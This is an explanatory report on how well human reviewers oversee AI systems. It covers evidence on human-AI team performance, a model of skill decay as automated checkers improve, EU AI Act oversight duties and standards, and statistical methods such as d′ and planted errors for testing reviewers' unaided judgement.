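A person working with an AI usually does better than the person would alone, but often worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that this shortfall was not detectable in the 2022 and 2023 studies alone.

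*AutoAnalysis* (2026) found the same pattern in newer research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Humans working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they caution that the results do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

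The 2024 review has the most useful result on whether to test people alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In almost all of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

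They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

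If this result is right, unaided skill contributes to good teamwork even when the AI is available, which is a reason to measure it. But the result also suggests that where an AI is much better than the available reviewers, giving the reviewers the final say will lower accuracy. In that case, the employer should consider changing who decides, or recruiting better reviewers, before paying for a test.

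The 2026 analysis also found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. When work is split this way, people do their own part without AI, so their unaided skill affects every result.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that acts sensibly can still end up with reviewers who are of little use in an outage. The model does not assume complacency. The organisation knows that skills fade and that the checker will sometimes fail, and it bears all the harm that undetected errors cause.

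The model adds together the reviewing team's evidence from three sources: information available to anyone, such as the results of elementary tests; the reviewers' trained skill; and the automated checker. The total determines what share of errors the team detects while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sound cases.

The more evidence a team already has, the less it gains from adding more. By the model's formula, the least and most skilled reviewers in Gan and Gan's illustration would detect 53 and 87 per cent of errors with the weakest checker, and 99.3 and 99.9 per cent with the strongest. The same difference in skill adds 34 percentage points with the weakest checker and about half a point with the strongest.

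Skill costs money to maintain. In the illustration, 15 per cent of it fades each period, and the organisation can replace it by having people do some routine work by hand, which slows production, or by training them. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the combined cost of maintenance and undetected errors. When the checker improves, the last bit of practice no longer prevents enough errors to justify its cost, so the organisation cuts it. The skill would still be valuable in an outage, but outages are too rare to change the decision.

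The table shows where this leads after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. All the figures are simulated.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
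| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would detect 12.6 per cent of the errors alone, so the organisation with the best checker has kept little skill beyond that. It recovers most of what it lost within ten periods because, in the model, it can start rebuilding at once and benefits in the next period. If training takes longer to work, an organisation has to keep more skill in reserve from the start.

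Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, and a period does not represent any particular length of time. The checker is down 20 per cent of the time in the long run, mostly in extended outages. Errors are equally common whether or not it is working, and everyone knows when it has failed. The table also shows the worst moment for a failure, when the organisation with the best checker detects 21.5 per cent of errors in the first period. The average over all the simulated outages is about 28 per cent.

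The main result depends most on the assumption that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other, which may not be true. If a tool produces many ambiguous warnings, an expert who can interpret them may become more valuable, and an organisation that bought a better version might then want more expertise. Gan and Gan acknowledge this and name findings that would count against their account, such as evidence that reviewers keep their skill despite practising less, or that training maintains it cheaply. No study has yet tested the whole chain from a better checker to less practice to worse performance in an outage.

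In the model, cutting practice is not a mistake. Over the long run, including outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent with the weakest. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3 per cent against 23.0. Guaranteeing that its reviewers would detect at least half of all errors at any time would raise its costs by about 15 per cent. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad an error during an outage would be and who would suffer from it. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30 per cent of the harm, it would keep so little skill that detection at the start of an outage would fall from 50 to 23 per cent.

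### The case for testing only the team

Many people would reply that patients and users benefit from what people and AI achieve together, and that an unused skill helps nobody. In a breast screening study that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) discusses, there were 12 per cent fewer interval cancers (cancers that appear between screening rounds) when radiologists had AI support than under the standard system of two radiologists reading each scan. How well those radiologists would have done alone makes no difference to the women screened. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the clinician and the model should be evaluated together, and that training doctors to outperform machines at detection is the wrong goal.

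Testing people alone could select the wrong ones. How well people work alone only moderately predicts how well they work with AI, so a strict pass mark might exclude someone who works superbly with the tool. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people working with AI did better than they had alone even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Neither their solo scores nor the AI's would have predicted this improvement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and models were the most accurate in simulations based on more than 2,100 medical cases.

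Maintaining old skills can also be a waste. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Now, 15 to 20 years later, he says they no longer need to. A hospital that had required regular practice in open surgery throughout that time would have spent a lot of time on a skill that was becoming obsolete.

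Another argument is that people who stop doing one task can do another better. In their letter on the Polish colonoscopy study, Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors with a detection AI may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. A test of unaided detection alone would measure the loss in detection but not the gains elsewhere. Van de Sande and colleagues think the study shows that this shift is already happening, but its researchers did not measure how doctors divided their attention, so it remains a hypothesis.

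These arguments are a good reason not to judge reviewers by their unaided scores alone, but a less convincing reason to drop those scores altogether. Surgeons could safely give up open surgery for many complications once better technology gave them another way to treat those complications, but until then somebody still had to know the old method. Van de Sande and colleagues say that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI switched off.

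Calculating joint performance also requires knowing how good the people are. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for approving an AI agent together with its human reviewers. The system accepts some of the agent's work automatically and sends the rest to people. Its reliability is the average of the agent's success rate on the accepted work and the people's success rate on the rest, weighted by the share of work in each group.

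Suppose the system accepts 70 per cent of cases and the agent gets 80 per cent of these right, which gives 56 good results per 100 cases. To reach a target of 76, the reviewers have to get 20 of the other 30 right. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation either measure the reviewers' success rate or assume it, and they report the lowest rate at which the system would still qualify. They also warn that the cases sent to people may be harder than average. If an organisation assumed a rate of two-thirds without checking it, its certificate would depend on a guess about its reviewers.

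### Judging work one cannot do

Even if overseers need some unaided skill, they may not need to be able to do the work themselves. People often judge things they could not have made. An editor can spot a muddled argument in a book without being able to write the book, and a reviewer can run a program and see that it gives the wrong total without knowing how to fix it.

This works best when the fault is visible in the output. To spot an omission, a person has to know what should have been there, which usually means redoing at least part of the work. A radiologist who can't find tumours can't tell that an AI has overlooked one. This may be why the readers in Taib's experiment were better at rejecting false flags than at finding cancers the AI had missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which people deferred to a machine more as its output became harder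 to check independently.

People may also learn to judge work by doing it, as Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest. But Gan and Gan note that reviewers could use simulations or specially designed exercises instead of routinely producing the work, provided the organisation checks whether these teach the same skill.

An unaided test should therefore ask overseers to judge work, and to produce it only when they need that ability to judge it. Someone who reviews factual claims should not fail because they write poorly. But if an overseer has to notice missing safeguards in a plan, the test might reasonably ask them to list the safeguards they expect before they see the plan.

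### When each side is right

Testing only the human and AI together is enough if three conditions are all met. The work can stop, or a second independent checker can take over, whenever the AI fails. Somebody regularly tests the AI on new cases. The joint test includes plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong. Where an AI is far better than any available person, testing the human alone may only confirm that human review is not much of a safeguard, but the organisation should know this before relying on that review.

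An organisation should test people alone if it has to be able to keep making decisions without the AI, or if it tells a regulator or its customers that human reviewers provide an independent check. That claim depends on what the reviewers can find on their own, so a joint score of 97 per cent is no evidence for it if the AI found nearly everything.

However, human skill does not always help with unfamiliar work. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment on three difficult tasks, in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it had learned from. An organisation that relies on its reviewers for cases outside the checker's range should therefore test them on unfamiliar cases, since a good score on routine ones may not carry over.

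Taib's method is a practical way to combine the two approaches. The same reviewers judge the same kind of cases with and without the AI, including many that the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who does badly both ways needs training or a different role. One who does well alone but accepts the AI's mistakes already has the skill, and may benefit more from recording a verdict before seeing the AI's than from training.

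## What does the law require overseers to be able to do?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not specify how an employer should prove that overseers are competent, whether they must be competent without AI help, or how they should maintain their skills. An employer that describes its reviewers as an independent check therefore has little guidance on how to support that claim.

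### What the AI Act asks for

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of how people use it, for instance in hiring, education or credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Companies whose engineers review AI-written code usually fall outside these rules, as do most content moderators, although the EU's Digital Services Act has separate provisions on moderation.

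Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of what each of the five would take.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this would take |
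|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowledge of the system and of what normal results look like |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Knowledge of automation bias |
| Interpret its output correctly | Training on the system and its interpretation tools |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Enough knowledge of the subject to tell that the output is wrong |
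| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Access to the controls |

The power to override an output comes closest to requiring independent competence, because overseers can use it well only if they have some other way of knowing the right answer. The provision on automation bias requires less because it concerns awareness of the bias, and the Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

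Being able to stop a system is also different from being able to do its work. A hospital that switches off a faulty triage system still has patients waiting, and Article 14 does not require its staff to be able to sort them without AI help.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring independent human judgement, but it does not specify whether the two people may use another AI tool to check the match.

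Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article's third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The 2024 version required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended this to require them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. It adds that organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit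 every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

The change makes it harder to argue that Article 4 obliges an employer to test anyone. Even the old wording gave little support for requiring tests of overseers' judgment, since AI literacy is mainly knowledge about AI rather than skill at judging a particular kind of work.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Of the three articles, only Article 4 currently applies.

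| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Assign oversight to competent people (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

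The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so employers already know the requirements they will have to meet.

Many overseers may remain outside the rules even after these dates. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic still using an unchanged diagnostic system in 2030 may therefore have no duty under Article 26 to put a competent person in charge of it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well.

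### What the Act leaves open

Article 26 does not define "necessary competence", but one can argue that it includes competence without AI help. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who cannot recognise an error without the AI does little to prevent harm when the AI is wrong. If a deployer plans for staff to take over during an outage, the competence they need must include doing the work without the AI.

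The EU AI Act does not prohibit AI help with oversight. Article 14 refers to interpretation tools and allows providers to build oversight measures into the system. A deployer could reasonably claim that its reviewers are competent because they catch errors with the help of a second AI checker. The text does not settle whether reviewers must also be competent without that help. The argument that they must is persuasive where staff have to take over from the system, but a deployer with a different plan for outages has a good case that they need not be.

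The Act also sets no minimum amount of practice and no date by which an overseer must pass another test, while the American rules for nuclear reactor operators include both. An employer could train someone in 2027, give them an AI that does most of the checking and never test them again. If their skill later faded, they would arguably no longer have the necessary competence, but nothing in Articles 14 or 26 would require the employer to find out.

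The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, which may clarify some of this. Laws elsewhere are unlikely to help. Langer and colleagues say that Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda already enforce similar requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but that these are less specific than the EU's.

### Standards and official guidance

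Technical standards could supply the missing detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one written to support an EU law), authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft European standard on human oversight is part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which DIN, the German standards institute, published in August and opened for public comment until 7 October.

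The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the Act's reference to awareness. Other clauses cover overload, training material for overseers and how quickly people must be able to react. But the only clause with competency requirements in its title concerns people who manually review remote biometric identifications. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it is a less obvious guide for a hospital or bank deciding whether its own staff are good enough.

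Providers may end up making part of that decision. VDE, a German technology association, described an earlier plan for the standard in which a system's instructions for use would state what competencies overseers need. This would give deployers definite requirements, but a provider does not know what each customer will do during an outage, and strict requirements could make its product harder to sell. A deployer should treat the provider's requirements as a minimum and add any other competencies its own plans depend on.

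ISO/IEC's international draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers human control and monitoring of AI. The draft was open for comment until February 2026. ISO/IEC intend it for all types of organisation, but it sets no requirements. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical recommendations for use until the European standards are ready.

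Standards bodies can write competence requirements for a particular job. The European body CEN, for example, has drafted *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025). A similar standard for overseers would be harder to write, because a radiologist and a loan officer need very different knowledge, but it could at least specify how to test overseers.

### Checklists and performance tests

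Langer and colleagues describe two ways an auditor might check compliance with Article 14. The simpler is a checklist, with which the auditor confirms that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that the overseer has had adequate training on the system and that there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other kinds of audit. But an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss most of the AI's errors, because no item measures how well they oversee the system.

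The alternative is an empirical test in which overseers monitor the AI for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override wrong decisions. Researchers could also compare arrangements, such as several ways of explaining the AI's output, to find out which helps overseers most. Such tests produce direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to design them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

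They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. If a reviewer meets every item on it but misses most errors, nobody runs the test that would have exposed the problem. It would be safer to test performance wherever a missed error could seriously harm someone, even when every item on the checklist is met.

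Neither method fully settles what counts as a correct judgement. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so two competent overseers could disagree about whether a hiring recommendation is unfair. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that an organisation can always claim in hindsight that its approach was the best available. An employer can guard against this by writing down the right answers and the pass mark before anyone takes the test.

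They wrote a short position paper and have not tried either method. The empirical test they describe also takes place with the AI running, so an employer that relies on its reviewers during an outage would need a separate unaided test.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why putting a person in charge often achieves little. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of oversight, but it does not interpret the law.

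Two of these assumptions concern the technology. Organisations assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. But a system may be unable to recognise an unusual case or pass it on. The EDPS recommends, for instance, that an automated welfare system alert a person when someone's income records conflict with their declared income. Without such alerts, overseers have to find the difficult cases themselves.

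Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. Organisations assume instead that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the algorithm. They might have reached the same conclusions independently. To find out whether officers deferred to the algorithm, the police would have needed to record what they decided in similar cases without seeing the rating.

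A further assumption is that overseers have real authority. People may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Better unaided skill might help people who feel unqualified, but not people who formally lack the power to intervene. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

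The EDPS also rejects the assumption that people and machines work better together, citing the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It describes the pilots as distrusting the automatic system but blames overreliance on automation, which is not entirely consistent. The crashes are better evidence for its other point that pilots struggled to override the system because they had too little information and training.

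### Time, information and authority

Gaube and colleagues turn these concerns into five conditions that an organisation can check. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening also requires that overseers have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and that a suitable intervention is feasible.

Suppose a recruiter oversees an AI that shortlists job applicants. If the recruiter sees only the shortlist, they can't spot a wrongly rejected applicant, however good their judgement. If they can see the rejected applications but have one hour to check 500 of them, they may miss the strong one. And if reinstating an applicant requires a manager's approval that takes a week, the vacancy may be filled before approval arrives. A test of unaided judgement would measure whether the recruiter can recognise a strong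 application, but it wouldn't detect any of these problems unless it reproduced the working conditions.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify its bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either would alone. An employer needs to decide which form it expects before it can define the competence its overseers need. Handover depends most directly on unaided skill, while synergy also requires people to know when to leave a good output alone.

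The researchers conclude that organisations must invest in maintaining overseers' expertise, and warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. An employer that certified its reviewers but paid them per case cleared would discourage them from using the skill it had tested.

Researchers from several disciplines developed the framework in a seminar and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they used it to find a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework can therefore help an organisation find gaps in its plans, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduces errors or harm.

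An employer can find out how much time pressure affects reviewers' accuracy by testing them on comparable cases, first with the time they get at work and then with much more. If they catch most errors in ten minutes but few in two, they have the skill and need a lighter workload. If they miss the errors either way, neither more time nor more authority will make them competent.

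## How can unaided judgement be measured?

An employer can measure how well its reviewers judge without AI by switching the AI off and giving them cases with known answers. It then counts the errors they miss and the sound cases they wrongly flag. A rough score is easy to get, but detecting a modest loss of skill in one person takes hundreds of cases. Reviewers may also behave differently in a test than at work.

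### Building the test

Suppose a software company wants to know whether its reviewers could find security faults if its automated checker went down. Gan and Gan would have it first specify which errors the reviewers must detect, and by when. "Changes that let one customer see another customer's data, caught before release" is narrow enough for two people to agree on whether a given change belongs in the category, whereas "security faults" is too broad. The test cases should also resemble the work reviewers would do during an outage, including unfamiliar code if the checker is likely to fail because the software has changed too much.

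The company then has to decide what reviewers may use during the test. The sensible choice is to allow whatever they would still have in an outage, such as documentation and a debugger. Web search is awkward because many search engines now show AI-written answers. For remote tests, Trattner advises researchers to record how they checked for outside help. Such checks matter because about a quarter of the programmers in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI despite explicit warnings not to.

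The test cases must be new to the reviewers, and other people must have settled the correct answers. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) shows how much effort this can take. The researchers built five sets of about 110 mammograms each to test American radiologists. They counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 12 months of the scan, and as cancer-free only if she received none for at least 24 months. Three senior specialists who did not know the outcomes also judged whether each woman should return for further tests. The researchers used the answer that at least two specialists agreed on, and the specialists resolved the remaining cases at a meeting.

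The specialists' judgement provided a second answer key. A scan can look suspicious enough to justify more tests even if the woman turns out to be healthy. A code reviewer may likewise have good reason to question a change that proves harmless, and scoring this as a false alarm would penalise good judgement.

Test cases also can't be reused indefinitely. Peh and colleagues note that once a question circulates among candidates, it no longer measures what it did. Trattner recommends using different cases in each round and rotating matched sets between people. If everyone took set A in January and set B in June, a harder set B would look like a loss of skill.

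Where real errors are too rare to test reviewers, the company can plant known errors in changes that it has otherwise verified. Without that verification, a reviewer who found a real error that nobody else had noticed would be marked as raising a false alarm. Gan and Gan compare this method with the long-standing practice of planting faults in software to test whether automated tests catch them. The method only measures how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

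The errors should be spread over many separate pieces of work. Peh and colleagues report that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so the score on a short test depends heavily on which tasks a person happens to get. Errors in the same long document are also not independent trials, because a reviewer who misunderstands the document may miss them all.

Peh and colleagues also propose an unaided measure for work that people do with AI. After a candidate submits the work, the examiners lock it, switch off the AI and ask short questions about it. An answer is right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work is wrong. In earlier research they cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. These questions could help identify a reviewer who approves reports without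 understanding them, but they do not measure how well the reviewer finds errors in new material.

### From counts to a single score

The sensitivity index d′ combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. Someone who guesses flags correct cases as often as errors, and so scores 0. The experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, would score about 1.13.

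Gan and Gan work through an example from their simulated organisation with the intermediate checker.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The same reviewers could catch more errors alone by flagging more readily. If they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, they would catch 78.9 per cent of errors, but their d′ would still be 1.645 because only their threshold for flagging would have changed, not their ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, makes the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish better discernment from greater suspicion. An employer needs to know whether a reviewer has a poor threshold, which clearer instructions may fix, or a low d′, which requires training.

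In Gan and Gan's model, each independent source adds evidence, and d′ grows with the square root of the total, so the squares of d′ add up rather than d′ itself. The reviewers' d′ is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. Squaring these gives 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.5. A checker that good would catch about 80 per cent of errors by itself at the same false-alarm rate. Of the reviewers' 2.71, people without special training would have 0.25, so the other 2.46 comes from trained skill.

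The subtraction assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the checker's, and that the reviewers make full use of the checker's evidence. Both assumptions often fail. The same cases tend to be hard for both people and machines. In Taib's experiment, mammogram readers caught fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they had the AI than when they worked alone.

The company can check these assumptions by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's own d′ squared is 6.25 but it adds only 4 to the reviewers' d′ squared, either its judgements overlap with theirs or the reviewers are not using it well, perhaps because they defer to it. The comparison cannot separate these causes. Part of the shortfall may also be because the checker reports only pass or fail, which gives reviewers less information than a graded score.

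The formula for d′ assumes that reviewers' impressions of faulty and sound cases follow bell curves of equal spread. The company can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision and using the answers to work out how their hit rate would change if they flagged cases more or less readily. If the assumption is wrong, Gan and Gan recommend a different index.

### How large a loss would the test miss?

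With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the reviewers' d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. If one reviewer catches 50 per cent of the errors, their true hit rate at 5 per cent false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. A test of this size can distinguish that reviewer from one who catches 90 per cent of errors, but not from one who catches 60 per cent.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. A reviewer with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate wrongly flags only about five in 100, so a difference of two or three changes the score considerably. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, but at five minutes a case it lengthens the test from about 17 hours to about 42.

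Measuring a decline is harder still, because it requires two tests, each with its own measurement error. One reviewer's hit rate would have to fall from 50 to about 25 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation. The table applies the same approximation to groups. It assumes that every reviewer takes two tests of 100 errors and 100 sound cases, keeps a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and declines by the same amount.

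| Fall in unaided hit rate | Fall in d′ | Reviewers needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 45% | 0.12 | About 70 |
| From 50% to 39% | 0.27 | About 14 |
| From 50% to 16% | 1.0 | 1 |

In Gan and Gan's illustration, one period without practice or training would cause the five-point fall. The fall to 39 per cent matches the relative drop in the Polish colonoscopy study. A test of this size would probably not detect either fall in an individual. An employer can therefore use it to find reviewers far below the standard, or to track the average of a large team, but not to detect one person's gradual decline from year to year. The reviewers in a team should also take different cases from one another. If they all took the same second set and it happened to be harder, testing more people would not reveal the problem.

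If a reviewer catches every error or never raises a false alarm, the formula gives an infinite d′. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, so a reviewer who catches 10 errors out of 10 has a hit rate of 10.5 out of 11. This correction makes the score depend on the length of the test. A perfect record on 10 errors and 20 sound cases gives a d′ of about 3.7, while a perfect record on 100 of each gives about 5.2. Employers should therefore not use corrected scores to compare reviewers who took tests of different lengths.

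### Past use of AI and present access to it

Many employers may test their reviewers with and without AI to find out how using it has affected them. Trattner distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse in such a test. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference that past use of AI makes to people's later judgement of new cases without it. The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference between how people perform now with the tool and without it, which is not a measure of lost skill, despite the name.

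Suppose reviewers who have used AI for a year judge 90 per cent of cases correctly with it and 70 per cent without it. The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference, 20 percentage points. It does not show how the year with AI affected their unaided judgement. If they had worked unaided that year, they might now judge 80, 70 or 60 per cent of cases correctly alone. Using AI would then have lowered their unaided accuracy by ten points, left it unchanged or raised it by ten points, but the Tool-Removal Cost would be 20 points in all three cases. It would also rise if the company bought a better AI, even if the reviewers had not changed.

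To measure the Epistemic Transfer Effect, researchers need to compare AI users with people who spent the same period doing something else. Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to practise with AI, practise without it or do an unrelated activity, then testing everyone without AI on new cases, for example one or two weeks later. The result depends on which group the AI users are compared with. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later score 70 per cent, while those who did not practise score 60 per cent. The AI users learned something from practising, but no more than they would have learned without AI. An employer introducing an AI tool could give it to teams in random order, as Gan and Gan suggest, and test all the teams unaided during the rollout.

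Even measuring the Tool-Removal Cost requires careful design. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults checked health claims. After practising, people in the two AI groups judged four claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 per cent in one group and from 92.1 to 64.3 per cent in the other. But everyone judged the unaided claims last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the gap. Trattner concludes that researchers should decide at random which cases come with AI.

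A certificate of independent competence needs the unaided score itself, 70 per cent in the first example, rather than either difference. The Tool-Removal Cost indicates how much worse decisions would become during an AI outage, and the Epistemic Transfer Effect would help an employer decide whether reviewers need more practice without AI.

### When errors are rare

A test in which half the cases contain errors is efficient, but few people encounter errors that often at work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues, who slipped 100 mammograms showing cancer into ordinary clinical work, slowly enough that cancer appeared in only about 1 scan in 100. Six radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a test where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The settings also differed in other ways, so rarity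 may not explain the whole gap.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that research on airport security attributes the problem to a change in how readily people flag things. Such a change can have a large effect even if skill stays the same. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 who wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases in a test will catch half the errors. If the same reviewer is more reluctant to flag cases at work, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of sound ones, they will catch about a quarter of the errors.

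Another experiment that Miglioretti and colleagues cite only partly fits this explanation. Fourteen radiologists read sets of chest images with five different proportions of abnormal cases. The proportion did not affect how well they told abnormal images from normal ones. But they were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, whereas growing reluctance would have made them less confident. Measuring the effect in the reviewers concerned is therefore safer than correcting their scores by a formula.

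Adding sound cases makes a test more precise and somewhat more realistic, but in a test with 400 sound cases and 100 errors, a fifth of the cases are still faulty. To match a workplace where 1 case in 100 is faulty, a test with 100 errors would need 10,000 cases. The practical alternative is to plant errors in ordinary work over several months.

### Fictitious threats at airports

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb in an X-ray image, so many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer detects the threat and gives feedback. Officers therefore see threats more often, which should keep them more alert, and the airport can calculate a hit rate for each officer. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that, under EU rules, officers at many airports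 who fall below a minimum hit rate must have further training and pass an image-interpretation test before they resume screening.

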